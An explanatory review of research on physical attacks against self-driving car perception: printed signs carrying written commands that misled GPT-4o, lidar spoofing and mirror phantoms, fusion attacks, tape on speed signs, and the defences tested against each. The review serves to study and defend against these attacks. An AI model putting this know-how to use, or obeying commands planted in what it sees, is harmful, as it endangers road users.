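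The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but colour could still determine whether the attack worked. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the full method had a success rate of 72.8%. The rate was 25.5% with the best phrases in plain colours, and 6.3% with optimised colours but a poorly chosen phrase. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown, so a passer-by might not understand the command.

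Ordinary adversarial patches did much worse. Against a third model, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. A sign with a few words is also smaller, easier to make and less likely to look like an attack.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked images, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. It works best against attacks the engineers anticipated. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested it against a scratch on a camera lens that creates a streak of light and distorts distance estimates. A new scratch designed against the retrained model got around the defence. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error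 worse.

Comparing two cameras didn't solve the problem either. When only one lens of a commercial stereo camera was scratched, the system reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* concludes that a good defence probably has to inspect the lens. Unlike an attack with a printed sign, this one requires touching the camera.

An attack detector raises an alarm when the images look wrong, without changing the driving model. AD², by Sahu and colleagues, compares images from the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, and compares each frame with the previous one. An attack that corrupts the images should make them inconsistent. In CARLA, AD² correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference and small digital changes that create ghost objects. It took 0.16 milliseconds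 per sample.

The test behind the perfect score was easy in one respect, because AD² had trained on the same three attacks, although on a different route. AD² would also probably do badly against most attacks that use printed patterns. A patterned sign is a real object, so it appears in the right place in both cameras' images and moves normally from frame to frame, leaving no inconsistency to detect.

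Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AD². They argue that evading it would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid the noise of a real street. This argument is plausible for two of their attacks but not for the digital one, where the attacker controls individual pixels and could include AD² in the optimisation. Detectors have a poor record against attackers who take them into account. Sahu and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors.

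Trackers rely on consistency over time, which has protected cars more reliably than any of these. But SysAdv is in effect an attack by someone who knows about the tracker. Wang and colleagues didn't need the tracker's exact settings, because they designed the attack for a cautious tracker and it worked on others too. Checking for consistency over time should be a better defence against anamorphic art, because the picture looks right from only one distance, while a real car doesn't change shape as the camera approaches it. However, Shuvo and Hossain's attack leaves so little time that a check over many frames might finish too late.

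Some defences mathematically guarantee that no patch up to a given size can hide an object, though the guarantee wouldn't extend to a texture that covers an entire vehicle. Wang and colleagues recommend testing how these defences affect the whole car, which would be more useful than another per-frame score. They also suggest checking the camera against lidar, as *RACF* does with its model car. That should expose a painted or projected obstacle, because the road beneath it is flat, but lidar has its own weaknesses, including vulnerability to laser attacks.

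Rampazzi's team addressed the cause of the stereo error by changing conventional software to recognise a repeated pattern and avoid accepting a wrong match. They modified the AI models separately and tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. An attacker who knows about the software defence can't get around it just by choosing different stripes, because any pattern that repeats within the search range creates the ambiguity that the software detects. The attacker might still find a pattern that misleads the matching without repeating regularly.

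Defenses against written commands are only proposals so far. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that look for injected instructions, training that teaches the model to ignore them, and guarantees like those for patches. They reject the simplest fix, making the system ignore text, because a driverless car has to understand a road worker's handwritten sign. The car also can't check the identity of everyone on a public street. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given the rest of the scene, which GPT-4o failed to do in the model-car test.

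## Experiments on lidar and on combined sensors

Lidar can serve as a check on a car's cameras only if an attacker can't corrupt the lidar too, and researchers have been finding ways to corrupt it since at least 2015.

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. If an echo arrives after a time Δt, the surface that reflected it is at a distance

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

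where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An object 20 metres away returns an echo after about 133 billionths of a second, and an error of 10 billionths moves it by 1.5 metres. Distance and pulse direction together give one point in space. A full scan, typically repeated ten times a second, produces a cloud of such points, in which an object detector looks for cars and people.

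### How false pulses add and remove points

A lidar's receiver measures when light arrives, whatever its source. If an attacker shines a stronger pulse of the right wavelength into it, the lidar can record that pulse's arrival time instead of the real echo's. To add an object such as a wall, the attacker has to time many false pulses to trace out its shape, which requires knowing where the lidar is pointing at each instant. Older lidars scan in a fixed pattern, but many newer ones vary their timing at random, which makes this synchronisation practically impossible.

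Removing an object is easier than adding one because the false points don't have to form a shape. A rapid stream of pulses replaces the real distances with scattered ones, so the points no longer trace a pedestrian's outline. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), the direct predecessor of *On the Realism*, showed that such an attack could work on newer lidars despite their random timing.

It worked much less well on lidars with pulse fingerprinting, a feature that manufacturers added to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. The lidar appears to send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them at random and reject any echo with the wrong gap. Because no measurement is exact, the lidar has to accept gaps within some tolerance T_α. If the false pulses arrive T_A apart, the chance that they pass the check is, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in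 *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, estimated in 2025,

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

Fingerprinting therefore fails completely once the false pulses come closer together than the tolerance. In practice, overheating protected the lidars, because an attacker's laser that fires this fast gets too hot and becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. The older attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting lidars, the Hesai AT128 and XT32. Sato and colleagues reduced the overheating and, in an indoor test, removed 100% of the points from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. The older attack was already enough against a third model, the Livox Mid-360.

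A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more laser power for each measurement. Eye safety limits that power, and using more of it for authentication would shorten the lidar's range.

### From the laboratory to 60 km/h

Nearly all earlier experiments took place indoors or in car parks. In the survey by Sato and colleagues, the fastest approaching target had moved at 5 km/h and the longest attack range was 15 metres. No one had attacked a vehicle while driving software was controlling it.

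Sato and colleagues rented a private test road and put their equipment 2 metres from the lane. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the equipment. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment, and the researchers measured its effect over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

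They tested two newer lidars this way. They used the new attack on the AT128, and the older one on the Livox Horizon because it has no fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with and without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
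| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The paper's main claim, a success rate of at least 96% up to the braking distance, is true only for the Horizon. That distance is 20 metres and excludes reaction time. At 60 km/h, a one-second reaction adds 17 metres, so a car would have to detect the pedestrian at nearly 40 metres. The Horizon's detector missed the pedestrian in every scan until well past that point.

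The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 40 metres the attack clearly worked. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no visible difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. At the other five speeds, the miss rate under attack in that range was 40% to 50%, no higher than without one. Between 10 and 20 metres, the attack raised the miss rate at 60 km/h from 50% to 72%. In the last 10 metres, the detector did better under attack than without one. This makes little sense and suggests that some of these figures come from very few scans. At ten scans a second, a car at 60 km/h collects only about 24 scans in each 10-metre band over four runs.

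Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and so didn't fire. They expect a better receiver to fix this. If they are right, fingerprinting made the attack harder and more expensive but is not a lasting defence. They also hid a parked car from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds, but the lidar was stationary, 12 metres away.

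### The test in which software drove

The 60 km/h runs measured only what the detector missed. To see whether a vehicle would crash, Sato and colleagues ran a separate closed-loop test with a small research vehicle and the open-source driving system Autoware.ai. They placed an SUV-sized inflatable car on a private road at night. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it during the removal attack.

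The vehicle was travelling at only about 5 km/h, to protect the facilities. A vehicle can brake to a stop in well under a metre at that speed, so the test doesn't show that the attack would keep working over the distances that matter on a road. The slow approach did make the attack harder in one way, because the attacker had to keep the obstacle hidden for about 25 seconds.

The equipment was also easier to fool than a modern car's. The lidar was an older Velodyne with a fixed scan pattern, and the detector grouped nearby lidar points into objects with no camera data to check them against. A crash at 60 km/h with a newer lidar is therefore an extrapolation from two experiments, although Sato and colleagues consider it very likely to be feasible.

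They also made the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stop for a wall that didn't exist, and it remained stopped for as long as the attack continued. This attack relied on the old lidar's fixed pattern, so random timing should prevent it.

The removal attack leaves an unnatural scatter of random points, which software could recognise as jamming without relying on fingerprinting. The car could then slow down, even if the software couldn't recover the hidden object. Sato and colleagues recommend this kind of check but didn't test one.

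### Mirrors and other attacks without false light

Fingerprinting can't help when every pulse is genuine. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed ordinary mirrors, costing about $60 in all, where a lidar's beams would hit them. A beam that bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way has travelled along a bent path, but the lidar places the point straight ahead, at a distance of

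$$d_{measured} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where d_LM is the distance from lidar to mirror and d_MS the distance from mirror to object. If the mirror is 8 metres away and reflects a car 5 metres from it, a phantom car appears 13 metres away, behind the mirror. The reflected object can even be the approaching vehicle itself. On a real test vehicle running Autoware, the phantoms caused emergency braking. A mirror can also hide an object, such as a traffic cone, by deflecting the beams that would have hit it.

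Some of the same researchers have since built a defence, *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026). It looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then for points that seem to lie behind them. An opaque mirror blocks the direct path, so those points must come from a reflection. They are also too dim, because the light loses power at the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light returns only 64% of the usual echo. Once several scans give the same result, the software deletes the points.

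On nine recordings of the original attack, MirrorGuard deleted 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points. This low error rate matters because a filter that deletes points could hide a real obstacle. In simulated drives with Autoware, a vehicle without the defence stopped for the phantom and was hit by a car behind. With the defence, this never happened. MirrorGuard covers only flat mirrors that add objects, not mirrors that hide them, and it doesn't address the effects of bad weather.

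Two other methods also work without false laser pulses. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference on five lidars to add points, remove them or switch the sensor off. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used materials that lidar measures poorly to create false "shadows", the empty areas that normally appear behind solid objects. Detectors implicitly rely on these shadows, so a false one can change their output.

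### Whether more sensors solve the problem

The usual defense against these attacks is sensor fusion, which combines lidar with cameras and often radar. A laser aimed at a lidar doesn't affect a camera, so the camera should show an empty road when the lidar falsely detects a wall. If an attack on each sensor succeeds 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, both sensors will fail together only 1% of the time.

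How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes only for objects that both sensors report, an attacker has to fool both to make it brake for a phantom, which succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker who wants to hide a real object has to fool only one of them, which succeeds 19% of the time. If the car brakes for anything either sensor reports, the two figures swap. Real fusion software uses subtler rules, often learned from data, but has the same trade-off.

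There is good evidence that fusion stops crude attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that the lidar attacks of the time, which had fooled lidar-only systems, could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. The same paper then defeated fusion with the frustum attack, which exploits the fact that a single camera measures direction well but distance badly. The outline of a real car in an image corresponds to a wedge of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. False lidar points anywhere inside that wedge line up with the car in the image. Duke University's *WARNING* explains that a few points in front of or behind the real object are enough to confuse the system about the object's position. All eight perception algorithms tested were significantly vulnerable, including those that used fusion.

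Fusion also relies on some sensors more than others. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on lidar were especially harmful because of this reliance. The paper proposes monitoring whether the sensors' data are consistent and combining objects that each sensor has tracked separately, which significantly reduced the attacks' success.

An attacker can also fool several sensors with one object, in which case their failures are no longer independent. The best-known early example is MSF-ADV, from 2021. Its designers shaped a solid object so that the software interpreting the camera and lidar data would fail to recognise it, even though both sensors measured it correctly. In recorded driving data, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware. The team also 3D-printed the objects and scanned them with real sensors, but tested for collisions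 only in a simulator, where the car crashed in 100% of runs.

Adding radar doesn't necessarily help either. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026, first published in 2024) used two small objects to hide a vehicle from a system with lidar, camera and radar. They tested the attack on a real vehicle testbed, so their result is stronger evidence against relying on redundancy than MSF-ADV's results on recorded data, though it shows a failure of perception rather than a crash.

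In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, a more recent but weaker study, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested whether two separate attacks could make a camera and a lidar show the same phantom object. They pasted matching images and lidar points into 400 scenes from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and the detector reported the phantom in 85.5% of them. However, they took the phantoms from real cars and pedestrians in the same collection, so a detector that works properly should recognise most of them. The detection network, PointPillars, was designed for lidar points, and a network that ignored the camera could have produced the same score. They also assumed that an attacker could target both sensors at once, in the right places as seen from a moving car. That is probably the hardest part, and no one has shown it on a road.

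### Film over the sensor

The Perspective-Shift attack works on both cameras and lidars. Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented it in August 2026, and their paper won the best paper award at the VehicleSec symposium, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). They covered sensors with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle, so objects appear in the wrong direction. A 20° shift makes an object 20 metres away appear nearly 7 metres to one side, about the width of two lanes.

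The detector's confidence hardly changed because a shifted car still looks like a car, so a monitor that checks only for low confidence would miss the attack. The attack caused errors in lane detection and in the lidar-based estimate of the vehicle's own motion, which Calipari and colleagues warn could send a car into the oncoming lane. They tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle.

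Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car, although the sensors are within reach from outside. Redundant sensors should help reveal the film, because film on one sensor makes it disagree with all the others by the same angle in every scan, which is easy to detect. Film on both the camera and the lidar could hide that disagreement, but the direction of travel they measure would still differ from the one the wheels and inertial sensors indicate. Calipari and colleagues propose consistency checks of this general kind, as well as looking for optical traces of the film.

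### Recorded data, research vehicles and robotaxis

These experiments differ widely in how close they came to a self-driving car in traffic.

| Work | Where the evidence comes from | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Hasan | Recorded drives with false data added | Detection |
| MSF-ADV | Recorded drives, printed objects and a simulator | Detection; driving in simulation only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Real vehicle testbed | Detection |
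| Sato and colleagues, up to 60 km/h | Moving car with a human driver | Detection |
| Sato and colleagues, 5 and 15 km/h | Moving research vehicle under software control | Driving |
| Yahia and colleagues | Research vehicle running Autoware | Driving |
| Perspective-Shift | Simulation, laboratory and a research vehicle | Lane detection and motion estimates |

None of these experiments tested a robotaxi in service. Autoware is convenient for research because anyone can use it, but a company such as Waymo uses its own software and several kinds of sensor. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis may have countermeasures that outsiders don't know about. Before publishing, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving cars, and they report that one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

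## Tests on cars that people can buy

Researchers can seldom get access to a robotaxi, but they can rent a production car that reads road signs. The car's software is closed, so an attacker has to build an adversarial pattern on a surrogate model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the most promising published methods for hiding a sign on four production cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, two worked in every run and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacks weren't built for.

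### Which signs disappeared

Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already fooled models they were not designed against in physical tests. These were RP2 (the stop-sign stickers), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the code was public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

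Car C1 recognised only stop signs, cars C3 and C4 only speed limits, and car C2 both. The researchers tested each of these five functions against six patterns. For each pattern, a driver approached the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. The researchers judged the result by what the car displayed. A speed limit had to appear as the car passed the sign, which is when these cars normally show it, and a stop sign had to appear at some point before the car passed it.

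The cars displayed every unaltered sign. C2 failed to display the stop sign in all three runs with an RP2 pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and in all three with a SIB pattern computed on YOLOv5. The other four patterns had no effect on C2's stop-sign display, and no pattern worked against its speed-limit reader or the other three cars. On research models other than the one used to compute the pattern, RP2 had the lowest success rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%, and FTE had the highest, at 89.8%. FTE had also fooled a production car of an unnamed model in its inventors' tests, but it failed against all four cars here. Success against research models was therefore a poor predictor of success against these cars.

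Three runs are too few to rule out a moderately effective attack, because one that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. But all 84 runs of the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, so few of those combinations can have been that effective.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four, and a brand may use different cameras or software in different models.

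### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2's stop-sign warning stayed on until then.

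Once these cars detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker, like the one that protected the simulated car in Ningfei Wang's 2023 study of stop signs, drops an object within a few seconds of last detecting it. Because of spatial memorisation, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

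The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the four cars very well. C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six patterns, while the only function that failed was in a car that had it. The scoring may explain part of this, because a stop sign that appeared briefly before C1 passed it would apparently have counted as a failed attack, whether or not the car had memory. But differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be one major factor, and they couldn't check because the software was closed. They could rule out map data because the signs had just been put up on a car park roof and wouldn't be on any map.

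### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here d is the distance at which the detector can first recognise a clean sign. The tester divides d into n equal stretches and measures how often the attack succeeds in each. The success rate in stretch i is f_i for hiding a real sign and g_i for showing a false one. The car travels at speed v and must detect a sign for a time t before storing it. It covers a distance vt in that time, so the whole approach contains d/(vt) separate chances to store the sign, and each stretch contains d/(nvt).

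Suppose there are ten such moments, the attack has the same chance at each one, and the outcomes are independent.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically always |
| 99% | 90% | Practically always |

If a car looks for a sign at ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign has to work at all ten. With a 90% chance of working at each moment, it succeeds overall 35% of the time (0.9^10). A false sign has to fool the car only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives 65% overall (1 − 0.9^10). To succeed nine times out of ten, an attacker needs about 99% success at each moment to hide a sign, but only about 21% to show a false one.

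Treating the ten moments as independent exaggerates the contrast, because a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. If an attack with a 90% success rate per moment always either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, it would hide the sign throughout 90% of approaches. Real approaches presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues also applied the measures to the three hiding attacks on research models, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second. The per-frame columns give the average share of frames in which the attack hid a stop sign.

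| Attack | Worked on production cars | Known model, per frame | Known model, SysHA | Unfamiliar models, per frame | Unfamiliar models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 1 of 10 combinations | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The overall score for a hiding attack is a product, so a low success rate at any one range of distances lowers it sharply. RP2 hid the sign from its target model almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and its low rate at close range pulls down its overall score. For false signs, weak ranges hardly matter. SIB's inventors also designed a false stop sign. When they knew the model, it did much worse per frame than their hiding attack, but by the new measures it does better, 87.6% against 45.1%. On unfamiliar models the gap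 widens to 64.2% against 12.4%.

The average SysHA on unfamiliar models, 12.6%, is fairly close to the 6.67% on real cars, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but the two figures are for different speeds. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If it needs one second to store a sign, it has 22 chances to do so, and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach 9% of the time. At 35 mph, the car has about three chances, and the same attack would succeed 71% of the time. By the paper's formula, the car-park test may therefore understate how well these attacks would work at road speeds. C2's two failures are also more striking at such a low speed, because the patterns must have kept the sign hidden for almost the entire approach.

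### False signs, phantoms and false lane lines

The production-car test covered only hiding attacks, so it did not test the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, provides some evidence. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that people take for a logo or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The pictures could go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Like the hiding attacks, they had to work on software the researchers could not inspect, and they fooled the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands 97% of the time.

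This is well above 6.67%, and spatial memorisation predicts a difference in that direction. But the attack is also newer and may simply be better, so memorisation may not explain the difference. In tests on research models and under varied conditions, the attack averaged 83.3%. The unnecessary emergency stops that Ma and colleagues report happened in a simulator, not in the two cars.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, where it showed for a fraction of a second. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver, gave false alerts for projected road signs. The attackers needed no knowledge of the software and no special equipment apart from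 the screen or projector.

Accounts differ on how brief the image can be. Nassi and colleagues' summary gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. The security company Kaspersky attributes that figure to the Mobileye device and puts the Tesla's threshold at about 400 milliseconds. The longer figure fits better with a filmed test in which the sign stayed on screen for half a second. At 60 km/h, a car covers almost 7 metres in 400 milliseconds, and a driver who glanced at the mirror during that time would miss the image.

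The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which can't have detected a flat picture. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for anything the camera detects, even if no other sensor confirms it. Such a policy makes the car less likely to miss a real obstacle but easier to fool with a fake one, which is the same trade-off as in sensor fusion generally. Remembering every sign involves a similar trade-off. The researchers trained four small networks to judge whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings look real. Together, the networks caught 99.4% of the phantoms in their tests without rejecting any real objects, but the researchers didn't install them in a car.

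Tests of lane recognition had found the same asymmetry a year earlier. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road led a Tesla on Autopilot into the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers had first found that the car's lane recognition coped well with damaged markings, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. Three small stickers that suggested a lane line were enough to mislead it. Training a system to find lanes from very few clues helps it cope with damaged markings, but also lets a few well-placed false clues mislead it.

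### Two inches of tape

An attacker can also make a car misread a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader, using printed speed-limit signs with alterations that people would hardly notice. In a better-known case in 2020, the security company McAfee made two Teslas built in 2016 read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

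McAfee's researchers started with four stickers that they had designed to fool a webcam and a research model. The pattern transferred to the cars almost at once. The researchers then removed the stickers one by one, and the attack kept working. A single strip of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough. An attacker could therefore exploit the weakness without optimising a pattern, and dirt or a scratched sign might trigger it too.

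The error also affected the car's speed. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control, the car took the displayed limit as its target speed and began to accelerate. The driver braked long before the car reached 85 mph. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, notes that the video stops at 50 mph and that cruise control also responds to the car ahead, so the tape couldn't have made the Tesla ram slower traffic.

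Both cars used the EyeQ3, a Mobileye camera chip that Tesla stopped fitting in October 2016. Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Up to 5.7 million vehicles of all brands may have had the same chip, but nobody had tried the tape on the others. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, and the tape didn't fool it, though McAfee calls that test very limited.

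When a car misreads a sign, the effect of its memory depends on details that outsiders don't know. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range. If later readings replace earlier ones, then for a speed limit, only the last reading before the car passes the sign matters.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car went through it at about 40 mph. A Lexus fitted with a lidar from Luminar stopped. NDTV reports that Rober presented the test as a way to see whether Autopilot could be tricked, since it relies on cameras alone.

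The painting is a hiding attack, though a much cruder one than a patterned sticker. Memory can't help against it, because the car has to detect the wall at least once before it can store the wall's position.

Most of the dispute that followed was about which software the car was running. Some Tesla supporters claimed that Autopilot had been off. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* found in the footage that Rober had switched Autopilot on and that it switched itself off a fraction of a second before the impact. Rober put the gap at 17 video frames and said that he had touched neither pedal. Even at 24 frames a second, the slowest common rate, 17 frames last 0.7 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 13 metres in that time and needs about 20 to stop under very hard braking, so it could no longer have stopped when Autopilot switched off. Automatic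 emergency braking, a separate function, didn't act either.

A stronger complaint, from a post quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), is that Autopilot came on at 39 mph in one shot but at 42 mph, much closer to the wall, in the crash footage. If so, the video combined at least two runs, and viewers can't tell how long Autopilot had been in control before the crash. Critics also alleged, as Futurism reported, that Luminar had paid Rober, and argued that he should have used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable and more expensive system, instead of Autopilot.

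Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon ran the test with FSD, version 12.5.4.2, on a Model Y with an older computer, Hardware 3. Even with FSD, the car failed to stop for the wall on every attempt, and Paul had to brake by hand each time, InsideEVs reports. When he crept forward afterwards, the car began to react to its own shadow on the wall and detected the wall only when it was nearly touching it, according to Futurism.

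Paul then tried a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD version 13, which detected the wall and stopped. The newer software may not explain the difference, because the computer, the cameras and the vehicle had changed as well. The light had also changed, as some viewers objected in Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, and a shadow or a glare spot on a painted surface could easily decide the result. Testing both vehicles several times under the same light would have resolved much of this uncertainty in an afternoon.

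### Tests of Full Self-Driving in 2026

Most of the more recent tests of FSD involve no attacker. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes one at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. The testers put a dummy car and a dummy child on low moving platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. FSD set its own speed of 20 mph on the empty track, and the testers generated situations of varying risk for that speed. The car passed all ten of the situations they sampled.

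Ten passes are encouraging, but a system that fails one such situation in five would still pass ten in a row about 11% of the time. The more useful result is that the test worked without access to Tesla's data, so a third party could repeat it on any car, or after any update.

AMCI Testing (2026), an automotive research firm, drove FSD version 14.3.4 for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather and found it much better than before. Most of the remaining errors were in navigation. The firm had not yet tested it in rain or fog. The firm's director worries that such good performance leads drivers to stop supervising the system.

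A Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, got a less favourable result in July. It tested FSD over about 400 kilometres in three days, focusing mainly on slow streets. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones and exceeded the limit in 55% of them, at an average of 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids this, though it otherwise drove considerately around them.

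*Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the screen often showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h sign, yet the limit it displayed was 50. The car sped even though its detector had worked, whereas in the 2023 stop-sign simulations the detector often failed and the car still drove correctly. Outsiders can't tell why the car ignored the sign. Perhaps map data or a default limit for towns overrode it, in which case attacking the sign or improving the camera might make no difference. Johanna.be is an advocacy group and chose the kind of street where it expected problems, so the 90% error rate is weak evidence of how FSD performs on other roads. But nobody had tampered with the signs, and the rate was still far above the 6.67% overall success rate of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' study.

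### What the manufacturers replied

Tesla responded to Tencent Keen Security Lab's lane-sticker experiment by saying that drivers can take over with the wheel or brake at any time and should always be ready to. It said drivers would not face the conditions of a second experiment, in which an image on a television in front of the windscreen set off the wipers. The lab had also hacked into a Model S and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw in 2017 and tightened security again in 2018, both before it received the lab's report.

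An update can close a software hole completely, but a network that mistakes three stickers for a lane line has no single faulty line of code to correct. This is also why Nassi and colleagues insist that their phantoms are not bugs. They wrote to Tesla and Mobileye repeatedly between May and October. McAfee told both companies about the tape roughly three months before publishing. Both showed interest but had no plans to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled the problem, which fits McAfee's brief test of one.

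The argument that drivers are responsible came up again in 2026. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters about the Belgian findings, although it had recently released a study which found that cars using FSD don't speed excessively. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, said the driver remains entirely responsible. This is correct under the rules for a Level 2 system, and it's a fair reply to an attack that unfolds slowly, like the one in which the car accelerated towards 85 mph. It's a weaker reply when half a second of advertising makes a car stop suddenly, because the driver behind is also at risk and can't control the car that stops. The argument also depends on drivers paying attention, which AMCI Testing expects them to do less as the system improves. It doesn't apply to driverless taxis, which none of these tests involved.

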